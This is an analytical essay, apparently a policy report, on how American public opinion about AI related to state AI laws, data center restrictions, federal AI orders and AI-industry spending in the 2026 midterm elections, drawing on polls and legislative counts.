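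A better test may come in 2027, because salience rose sharply only in the autumn of 2026, after most of that year's sessions had ended. If salience matters as much as the weighted equation implies, states should pass more and stricter laws in 2027. The four legislatures that meet only in odd years will also return, so a simple comparison with 2026 would overstate the effect of salience.

### Laws that bind companies

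Most of the laws in these counts do little to restrict AI companies. Of the 144 laws that MultiState counted in 2025, 28 placed duties on private companies that build or use AI, most of them limited to one industry or use. Another 67 restricted deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and most of those laws punish the person who makes or shares them. MultiState examined the 136 laws enacted by late November and found 19 that bound only government agencies and 26 that bound nobody, such as laws setting up task forces. It classed only five as placing broad duties on developers or on the businesses that use their products.

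Laws that bind companies may also have come later than other AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* found 210 bills in 2025 that could affect private AI companies, and legislatures gave final approval to 20 of them. If those 20 are comparable with the Forum's 27 laws for 2023 to 2025, only about seven of the 27 date from 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough, because governors can veto bills that legislatures have passed, but it suggests that real restrictions on companies lagged the jump in concern by about two years.

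Scoring individual measures shows stringency better than counting them. In the table, a measure counts as tightening if it leaves companies with more duties or restrictions in the state's enacted laws than before, and as loosening if it leaves them with fewer or limits the state's power to regulate.

| Measure | Year | What it changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | 2024 | Duties to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions on hiring, housing and medical care | Tightening |
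| Veto of California's SB 1047 | 2024 | Nothing | Neutral |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | 2025 | Limits on the state's power to restrict computing | Loosening |
| Texas's HB 149 | 2025 | Bans on a few harmful uses | Slight tightening |
| California's SB 53 | 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | Tightening |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2025, amended 2026 | Nearly the same duties as SB 53 | Tightening |
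| Companion-chatbot laws | 2025 and 2026 | Warnings to users and procedures for dealing with self-harm | Tightening |
| Colorado's revision of its act | 2026 | Fewer duties and more exemptions | Loosening |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 | Yearly outside audits of large frontier developers | Tightening |

Six of the measures tighten regulation, two loosen it and one changes nothing. But the scores don't reflect how ambitious each law is, and several of these laws passed in a much weaker form than their sponsors had written.

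**California.** SB 1047 would have required developers to test frontier models for safety before release and let the attorney general sue over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying its standards were excessive. A year later he signed SB 53, from the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure rather than testing. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage risk, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

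Pew measured the same net concern, 40 points, in August 2024 and June 2025, so national mood cannot explain why Newsom rejected one bill and accepted the next. The obvious difference is that the second bill required less of the companies. A count of laws leaves out vetoes, so it would show California going from zero frontier-safety laws to one but would not show the compromise.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law closely, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They narrowed the definition of a large frontier developer to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The law is still stricter than California's in one respect, since it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety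 incident and California gives them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois went further than either. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits should make it harder for a company to publish a safety plan and then ignore it.

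Colorado's 2024 act was among the first state laws to address discrimination by algorithms across many industries. In 2025 its original sponsor proposed cutting the duties on companies that use AI, but the talks failed and legislators postponed the act to June 2026. They revised it in 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes broad exemptions and a significant cut in what developers and users of AI must do. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, still ranks Colorado's SB 26-189, which appears to be the same law, among the year's most significant employment AI laws. Both descriptions can be right, because the revised act is looser than the 2024 version but stricter than having no act, and an employer who had not prepared would mainly notice the duties that remain.

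Texas legislators narrowed HB 149 before passing it. The first version would have been one of the broadest AI laws in the country, but the final one dropped most duties on private companies. It bans AI that encourages self-harm or crime. It also bans using AI to discriminate unlawfully, but the law requires intent, which a discriminatory outcome alone does not prove. Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's original act.

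In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), Marc Levy of the Associated Press reports that legislators have generally replaced sweeping bills with narrower ones after governors rejected or derailed the earlier bills as too onerous for the industry. Governors of both parties weakened or rejected bills, while public concern stayed high. This suggests that worry about AI helps get a law onto the agenda, but that the industry and governors' own views have more influence over how strict it is. We would also expect this pattern if few voters follow the details.

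**Montana.** The Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, is the clearest loosening measure, but it repealed no AI rule. By Stanford's count, Montana had passed no AI laws before 2025, so the act restrains future legislators and agencies, who may limit computing only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored". It also adds one duty: anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure must keep a risk-management policy and a way for humans to override the system. About a tenth of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI at the time, so widespread optimism is an unlikely cause.

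**Companion chatbots** simulate a friend or partner. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI when a reasonable person might be misled, to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. New York passed a similar law in 2025. Babwah Brennen counted 14 more chatbot laws by July 2026, in six states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers and eight where Republicans did.

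Incidents probably influenced chatbot laws more than the general public mood did. Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, in October 2025, two months after Stanford HAI recorded new scrutiny of these chatbots following a widely reported teenage suicide. But Utah had already regulated mental-health chatbots in March, before that case. The December 2025 federal order against state AI laws also left room for such rules by exempting child-safety laws.

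### Why some states pass more laws

By Stanford's count, California passed 62 AI laws between 2016 and 2025, Maryland 28 and Virginia 25, while the typical state passed five. Missouri and Rhode Island passed none.

Parinandi and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to explain such differences. They collected the 181 AI bills that states considered between 2018 and August 2022, of which 27 became law, and estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varied with its economy, its politics, its residents' education and what its neighbours had done. Besides the links with unemployment and inflation described earlier, they found that states under full Democratic control and states with larger economies were more likely to adopt AI laws. The evidence for both was weak, because chance alone would produce a link that strong up to one time in ten. Adoption had no reliable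 link with the governor's party, the legislature's average ideology, Donald Trump's share of the vote or having a neighbour with an AI law, though states that voted for Trump proposed fewer AI bills.

Votes by individual legislators were more partisan. Parinandi and colleagues studied more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills. Some bills protected consumers, for example from discrimination by algorithms, and most of the others promoted the industry. Democrats and liberals were more likely to vote for the consumer protection bills, while votes on the other bills showed no clear party pattern. Party-line voting also grew faster on AI than on other subjects, and by 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote across all subjects.

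They explain the unemployment result by arguing that in hard times legislators fear voters will see AI as destroying jobs, and therefore avoid being seen to work on it. If that is right, fear of AI could reduce AI lawmaking, the reverse of the usual expectation.

The study by Parinandi and colleagues may not tell us much about how strict state AI laws are today. They did not measure what residents thought of AI. Their adoption model treats a ban and a subsidy alike, so a 2020 Utah law that created a university–industry partnership on AI counts as much as a law against biased algorithms. If states avoid AI bills in a slump, they might therefore be promoting AI less rather than regulating it less. The inflation figure is national, so it has only one value a year and cannot explain why states differ. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted legislative sessions for reasons unrelated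 to AI. All the data predate ChatGPT and the jump in public concern about AI.

The party in control of a state is still a better guide to the content of its AI laws than to whether it passes any. Babwah Brennen found that by July 2026, 69% of states under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 61% of those under full Republican control. The three states with broad frontier-safety laws, California, New York and Illinois, are all Democratic, while chatbot laws have passed in both Democratic and Republican states.

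States also copy one another's AI laws, so they can't be treated as independent cases. New York deliberately made the final version of its RAISE Act nearly identical to California's law, and a Massachusetts bill reproduced the same text. Parinandi and colleagues, however, found no effect of neighbouring states in the earlier period.

Public concern can explain why some states pass more AI laws than others only if it varies between them, and the available evidence suggests that it varies much less than lawmaking does. In a Civic Health and Institutions Project survey of nearly 21,000 people across all fifty states, half of adults had used a major AI tool, according to Shorenstein Center's *AI across America* (2025). Use was at least 40% in every state except West Virginia, where it was 33%. Yet West Virginia has passed seven AI laws, two more than the typical state. Northeastern University's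 *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that majorities in every state expected AI to affect their jobs within five years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most Californians wanted safety put ahead of innovation. National polls find much the same, so Californians' views can hardly explain why their state has passed twelve times as many laws as the typical one.

Views on regulation did differ by state, and not along party lines. People in Missouri and Washington were the most likely to complain of too little oversight, and people in New York and Tennessee worried most about government overreach. In a rough comparison of states with the same governing party, the state whose residents wanted more oversight had passed fewer AI laws by the end of 2025. Of the two states with Republican governments, Missouri had passed none and Tennessee seven. Of the two with Democratic governments, Washington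 had passed 12 and New York 18, including one of the strictest in the country.

A thermostatic response would produce this pattern, because people who already have more rules should ask for fewer new ones. But the survey asked about federal regulation, so respondents may not have had their own state's laws in mind. It also averaged only about 420 people per state, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points either way, and states at the top or bottom of a list of fifty are often there partly by chance. The result does count against the simple idea that legislators in more worried states write more laws, at least where AI is not yet a voting issue for many people.

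## Rules for data centers

Data centers house the computers that run AI models and most other online services. They use a great deal of electricity, and many need water for cooling. For about fifteen years, state laws on data centers did little except grant tax breaks, according to Babwah Brennen. In 2025 and 2026, states and towns began to restrict them, and most of the public turned against having one nearby. Public opinion and regulation changed much closer together in time here than they did for AI itself, where laws imposing duties on companies seem to have come about two years after public concern.

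### Polls on building one nearby

Four pollsters have repeated a question about local data centers. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports results from Heatmap, an energy news site that has kept its wording unchanged. The other results are in Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), which describes a Politico poll.

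| Poll | Place in the question | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | Near where you live | 42% (Aug 2025), 51% (Feb 2026), 70% (May), 75% (Aug) |
| Change Research | Your local area | 26% (Mar 2025), 52% (Dec), 65% (Apr 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Your area | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026), 61% (Jun–Jul) |
| Politico, in the Washington Examiner | Within 3 miles of your home | 28% (Jan 2026), 41% (Jul) |

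Only the changes within a row are comparable. A quarter of Annenberg's respondents and about a third of Politico's neither supported nor opposed, which keeps both pollsters' figures for opposition low. Opposition rose steeply in all four rows. Heatmap's figure moved 33 points in a year, while the largest change in answers to Pew's question about AI in general was 14 points.

Virginia, the largest American market for data centers, has a longer record. Halper, Clement and colleagues report in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers* that 69% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a new data center in their community in 2023, but only 35% were in March 2026. Cardinal News (2026) argues that the 2023 figures emboldened local officials to seek projects. If so, this is a rare American case of public optimism encouraging lax rules. But states had by then been granting tax breaks to data centers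 for more than a decade, and few pollsters asked about the subject for most of that time, so the optimism measured in 2023 cannot have prompted the first ones.

Local resistance was blocking and delaying data centers before national opinion turned against them. Data Center Watch, a tracking project that Halper and colleagues cite, counted at least 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025, worth $156 billion. Researchers at Caltech counted at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. Yet the country was evenly split in Heatmap's poll of August 2025, and supporters outnumbered opponents in Politico's poll of January 2026. Cities such as Madison, Wisconsin, and Chandler, Arizona, were already rejecting projects by then, according to E&E News' *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*. Opinion in those cities had presumably soured before it did nationally. News of their fights may also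 have spread the opposition, in which case the first local restrictions helped turn national opinion.

### What the new rules do

States had enacted 27 data center laws by July 1, 2025, and 28 by the same date in 2026, but the content of the laws changed. Babwah Brennen describes 2026 as the first year in which both Republican-led and Democratic-led states imposed new restrictions or duties on data centers.

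Several laws concern who pays for electricity. Utilities have often charged all their customers for power lines built to serve data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group cited by NationofChange, identified $4.3 billion of such projects approved in 2024 in seven states on the PJM grid, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Utilities added more than 95% of the cost to all customers' bills. A separate rate class lets regulators set a different price for data centers. Oregon requires facilities that use at least 20 megawatts to cover their share of grid costs, and its largest utility raised data center rates by 30%, according to TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills*. Oklahoma's 2026 act also covers costs a data center would leave behind if it closed or moved away.

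Bills requiring audits of data centers' energy or water use failed in 2025, but legislators passed several oversight requirements in 2026. Alabama's utility regulators now review contracts for very large power loads. Idaho went beyond requiring disclosure and limited which sources data centers can buy cooling water from.

Washington ended a tax exemption for data centers' replacement equipment, and Maine excluded data centers from its exemption for business equipment. Virginia's legislators did less, although voters there had turned against the state's tax breaks. The VCU Wilder School (2026) found 72% opposed to the sales-tax exemption. The state's 2026 budget kept about $1.9 billion a year in breaks and added a tax on data centers' energy use that should raise $600 million, about a third of that amount, according to the Augusta Free Press. Governor Abigail Spanberger had resisted cutting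 the breaks, asking how much local revenue Virginia would lose and whether it would be breaking contracts. Such contracts can keep a loose rule in place long after the public stops supporting it.

Pauses and bans are the strictest measures, and local governments have adopted most of them. By July 2026 dozens of cities had paused data center development and a handful had banned it permanently. Heatmap's count, which also includes counties and other kinds of restriction, had passed 530 by August. Legislators in at least twelve states had filed bills for a temporary halt by March. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York passed one. Maine's bill, passed in April, would have blocked new centers drawing more than 20 megawatts until the fall of 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

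### New York, from January to September 2026

In her January 2026 State of the State address, Governor Kathy Hochul spoke about protecting New Yorkers from the effects of data centers. In early June the legislature went further and passed a twelve-month freeze on permits (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it at first.

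Pressure on New York Governor Hochul grew in July, when New Jersey's governor signed three electricity laws, one of which created a separate rate-setting process for data centers. On July 10, the same week, the environmental law group Earthjustice pointed to those laws and accused Hochul of taking no real action (readMedia, *Governor Hochul*, 2026). On July 14, Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which pauses state environmental permits for large new data centers for up to a year while officials study their effects. The order exempts applications that were already complete. Hochul cited utility bills, water and noise as her reasons (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026).

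Protests continued after the order. About 200 people gathered in the town of Lansing to urge Hochul to sign the legislature's broader bill, which covers centers above 20 megawatts, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). More than 700 people signed a petition for a ban in the town of Oneonta. The bill was still awaiting her decision on September 2, when *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed it first among pending bills.

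A binding rule came about six months after the governor's first speech. In Heatmap's polls, national opposition rose from 51% to 70% between February and May, just before the legislature voted. This looks like rational anticipation, since Hochul faced an election in November. As governors have tended to do with broader AI bills, she sided with the public but chose a narrower measure than the legislature's.

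### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), which takes the count from CNBC. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that the data centers lost in 40 of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments restricting very large data centers, and that all ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

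In ballot measures on data centers, voters set the rules themselves, so these votes are the most direct cases of American AI policy responding to public opinion. The places that hold them are not a representative sample, because opponents have to organize before a measure can reach the ballot.

Elections also changed some of the officials who make the rules. Georgia elects its Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025, when the effect of data centers on power bills was highly contentious, and a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine both want to pause data center construction, so Maine's moratorium may return under a governor willing to sign it. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide campaign, and the same is true of the congressional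 races where data centers were a campaign topic.

### Local costs or feelings about AI?

Data centers can raise power bills, use up water and make a neighborhood noisier. They are also the most visible part of an industry that many Americans distrust. The new rules would be strong evidence that public sentiment toward AI changes regulation if that distrust drove them. But people may have been objecting to the local effects, in which case a steel mill might have met the same reaction.

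The timing suggests that the costs of data centers explain the rise in opposition better than pessimism about AI, which changed too little to explain it by itself. While opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, within the margin of error, and the share saying government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. Pew's measure of concern about AI rose two points in the year when Heatmap's measure of opposition to data centers rose 33.

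Annenberg also compared heavy users of AI with people who had not used it in the past month. Among nonusers, 54% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Although heavy users were less pessimistic, they opposed a local data center almost as often as nonusers did (60% against 64%).

Two polls disagree on whether mentioning AI makes people less supportive of data centers, and the much better one found little effect. In April 2026, Change Research described data centers with and without a mention of AI, and local opposition hardly differed. Davis, in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, a column partly funded by a data center company, reports that support in an Echelon Insights poll fell sharply when the center was for AI, for example from 27% to 10% among people over 65. But the second question asked whether knowing that a center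 would train AI models made people more or less likely to support it. The 10% are probably the people who answered "more likely", not everyone who would support an AI data center.

Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, makes the best case that general sentiment about AI drives opposition to data centers. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute randomly assigned 809 adults to judge one of four facilities within ten miles of home. Warehouses were the most popular, followed by nuclear power plants, data centers and landfills. Respondents also rated data center developers the most opportunistic. Cole concludes that people are judging the AI industry. But the four facilities differ in many ways besides their link to AI, and Cole's results show that people's willingness to accept one depended largely on the benefits they expected for their town.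 A third of those who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs unprompted, compared with 15% of those who judged a data center. I think people were objecting to a bad deal for their town at least as much as to AI.

In a survey described by Redmond Channel Partner (2026), attitudes to AI and big technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than living near one did. Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026). The rest may still be worried about costs, because a distant data center can raise their power bills. The survey is therefore weaker evidence that attitudes drive opposition than it seems.

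In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs. Most of the other reasons were concerns about AI. In a Harvard poll of November 2025, expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much to support for data centers as any other belief measured, and the link between expected electricity prices and support fell by about half once other beliefs were included (the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026)).

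Still, many people are reacting to costs they expect or have heard about rather than costs they have paid. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) found that the share blaming data centers "a lot" for electricity prices rose from 28% to more than half in nine months. Average prices had already risen 21% in the two years before ChatGPT. A consultants' report cited by E&E News found that data centers had not yet raised prices nationally, though they were linked to higher prices on the PJM grid. Even so, data centers were the most blamed of the listed causes in every region but the West. Distrust of AI companies may make the accusation easier to believe. Adults aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to blame data centers, and young adults' views of AI have also worsened the most.

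Feelings about AI probably add to the opposition to data centers, even though they did not cause its sudden growth. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that most were weighing a cost. But 22% said they would need more than $1 million, which compensation for noise and higher bills hardly explains. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that opposition fell from 57% to 38% when a proposed center came with such rules (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026).

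The laws deal with electricity rates, water, taxes and land, and don't regulate what AI systems do. Federal policy may have encouraged this. The December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted rules on data center infrastructure, so legislators who wanted to act on public unease had more freedom to regulate data centers than AI models.

### Have any restrictions been reversed?

No state or town appears to have repealed a data center restriction. The best-known reversal went against data centers. In April 2026, Prince William County, Virginia, stopped defending in court the zoning changes that would have allowed up to 37 data centers beside the Manassas battlefield.

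Most restrictions are less than two years old and opposition has not eased, so nobody can yet tell whether they would outlast it. The pauses will be an early test because they expire unless officials act. New York's lasts until July 2027 at the latest. If opposition is still high then and the state lets permits resume without strict conditions, the industry's influence or the lost revenue will have outweighed public opinion. If opposition has faded and the limits stay, that will be the first sign in American AI policy of a rule outlasting the opposition that produced it.

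## Federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026

While states and towns were restricting data centers, the federal government was mostly loosening its rules on AI. Public opinion doesn't obviously explain the loosening, since Pew's measure of net concern about AI stayed between 40 and 43 points in every reading from August 2023 to June 2026.

Presidents made most federal AI policy in these years by executive order, which the next president can revoke at once. The table shows the main steps.

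| Date | Step | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on safe AI | Tightening |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes it and orders agencies to remove barriers to AI | Loosening |
| May 2025 | The administration withdraws a rule limiting exports of AI chips and models | Loosening |
| May 2025 | Trump signs the Take It Down Act on intimate images | Tightening |
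| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws | None, but it stopped a loosening |
| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | Loosening, if the courts agree |
| March 2026 | The administration's framework for national AI policy | None, a proposal |
| By mid-2026 | The administration restricts or delays the release of some frontier models | Tightening |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | None, a draft bill |
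| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None, a proposed tightening |

Of the federal steps, Biden's order best fits the simple claim that fear produces strict rules, because it came less than three months after Pew measured the jump in concern. According to Stanford HAI, it introduced reporting requirements for advanced models, guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, and work on privacy, civil rights and the workforce. Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later he told agencies to suspend or rescind anything they had done under it that conflicted with his policy.

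Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and public concern about AI barely changed in that time. How long a rule lasts evidently depends on its legal form as well as on public opinion. Congress would have to pass another law to undo the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them. Congress could still tighten rules in a deregulatory year, at least where the harm was easy to picture and the restriction put little burden on AI developers.

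The administration cited national security when it tightened rules on frontier models, limits that Babwah Brennen had described by mid-2026. Pressure from voters is an unlikely cause, because most of the rise in AI's importance to voters came later, in September and October.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill goes much further than anything in force, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

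### Hearings and rule counts

Members of Congress paid far more attention to AI after 2022. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Public concern also jumped and ChatGPT spread in 2023, but yearly totals are too coarse to show which change came first.

The share of witnesses from industry also rose, from 13% in the Congress that began in 2017 to 37% in the one that began in 2025. Over the same period, the government's share fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%. Congress therefore increasingly learned about AI from the companies it might regulate. This does not prove that the industry gained influence, since legislators sometimes summon executives to criticise them.

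The number of federal AI regulations is a poor guide to how strict federal policy is. Stanford HAI counted one in 2016 and 58 in 2025, but the 58 include Trump's order to remove barriers to AI and his order against state AI laws. They also include the export rule that Biden's officials issued in January and Trump's officials withdrew in May. The Executive Office of the President issued 28 of the 58.

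### The 2025 loosening as a counterexample

Of all the American evidence, the 2025 reversal in federal AI policy fits worst with the idea that a worried public gets strict rules. Half of American adults were still more concerned than excited about AI, so federal rules should have kept tightening if policy followed the level of concern, or stayed about where they were if it followed changes in concern.

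The change of president predicts both the reversal of federal AI policy and its date. Pew found the same net public concern about AI in August 2024, before the inauguration, and in June 2025, after it.

Trump wasn't following Republican voters either, since most of them want more regulation of AI. He could ignore them at little political risk while so few Americans ranked AI among their priorities. His stated aim was American dominance in AI, and leading technology investors also wanted lighter rules, so rivalry with other countries and the industry's influence could both have contributed.

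### Did public opposition limit the loosening?

People who believe that policy follows opinion can reply that federal policy would have loosened further without public opposition. Their best evidence is the Senate vote on a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Most American rules written specifically for AI are state laws, so the ban would have mattered more than the loss of Biden's order. Only one senator voted to keep the ban, so almost all its supporters must have abandoned it.

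The vote was too lopsided to show whether senators were acting out of fear of voters or in defense of states' rights. If fear of voters had driven the vote, senators in close races should have turned against the ban more readily than those in safe seats, but 99 senators voted the same way.

Five months later, Trump pursued much the same goal by executive order. Under the order, a Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department identifies the laws it considers too burdensome. States that enact conflicting laws can lose some federal funding. The order is weaker than the moratorium because a president cannot cancel a state law himself, so his lawyers have to win in court. The Senate vote left the states with much more power than the moratorium would have, whatever the senators' reasons.

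The order exempts state laws on child safety and data center infrastructure, as well as rules for a state government's own purchases of AI. The first two exemptions cover subjects that had angered people. Lawsuits over AI companions had drawn national attention that August, and opposition to local data centers was already growing.

But hardly anyone campaigns about government purchasing, and states have traditionally controlled all three subjects, so respect for state powers explains the exemptions about as well as public pressure does. Trump also did not exempt laws that protect workers from AI, although most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. If the administration had based the exemptions on opinion polls, it would probably have included those laws.

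It remains possible that public opposition set an outer limit on deregulation. If so, it left Trump a great deal of room.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

The elections of November 3, 2026 were voters' first chance to change control of Congress after AI became a regular campaign subject. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the crypto and AI industries' combined spending at $250 million. AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026) reports this figure in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, citing a tracker that White runs.

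Most of the AI money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and its other large donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

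The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together they accounted for nearly 30% of all AI super PAC spending. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

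By the morning after the general election, news organizations had called twelve of the competitive races in which the two industries' super PACs had spent money, and the PACs' side had lost nine. White calculates that the PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

These losses are weaker evidence about AI than the totals suggest, because most of the money came from cryptocurrency companies. More than $64 million of it went into one Senate race in Ohio, to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. AI groups put only about $7 million into the nine losing races, going by White's figures for each. Nearly $1 million of that came from Public First, which wants more regulation and backed a House candidate in Alabama, so not all of the "industry" losses were the industry's. The pro-regulation side also won one of the clearest victories, in a Colorado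 House race.

The South Carolina Senate race is the clearest defeat for supporters of light regulation. AI groups spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, to help the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

### Losing, and losing because of AI

Andrews won in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats changed hands, including a Senate seat in Kansas that Democrats had last won in 1932. Republicans lost in Kansas with only $81,000 of spending by AI groups there, so Graham could have lost in South Carolina even without the data center issue.

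Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most of the Republicans backed by either AI network had lost, including most of those backed by the pro-regulation side. This suggests that they lost because of their party.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) uses statistics to argue that AI hurt Republicans. The magazine had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when the article appeared were boosters. This is weak evidence that being a booster hurt them, because Newsweek doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who narrowly won, which could be just as high. (The article also describes two of five defeated Republican senators as 60%, which should be 40%.)

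The same ratings suggest that the parties offered voters little choice on most AI questions. Republican and Democratic lawmakers had similar average scores on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but they differed on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voting for a Democrat in 2026 could therefore signal a view on data centers much more easily than a view on testing frontier models.

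Writers who strongly dislike the AI industry said that public anger at it helped shape the 2026 midterms. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, named data centers, AI and "tech oligarchs" among the biggest losers and described their opponents as united. TIME's Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also held that voters' anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, though its writer favors building data centers. He argued that Trump was almost the only national politician to praise them and that voters punished his party for it.

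However, Reason also mentions that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The writer attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult districts were more willing to try a new subject. Without a comparison of similar districts, the advertising figures can't show whether the message helped or hurt.

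### What voters told pollsters

Voters gave very different answers about AI depending on how pollsters asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports two polls from October, and Reason reports a third. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan described his own firm's results at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit poll results.

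| Poll | Question | Share naming AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding their vote | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, November | What drove their vote | 1% |
| CBS News exit polls, November | Whether data centers were a major factor | Over half |

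The first four polls made voters pick one issue, while the exit polls let them name any number of major factors. Both results can be true because most voters disliked data centers and took that into account, but very few chose a candidate mainly for that reason. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) found in *The Receipts* that the cost of living was the strongest motive among 3,000 midterm voters, who also mentioned health care, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran.

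Party loyalty could outweigh dislike of data centers. Most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data center in their area, but most still voted for Republican candidates. CBS News concludes that opposition to data centers benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed them voted Democratic. But large majorities opposed data centers and Democrats won the election, so most opponents would probably have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

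In a poll for Climate Power, a campaign group, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage does not measure how many votes Democrats won because of data centers, and the group has a stake in showing that the issue helped.

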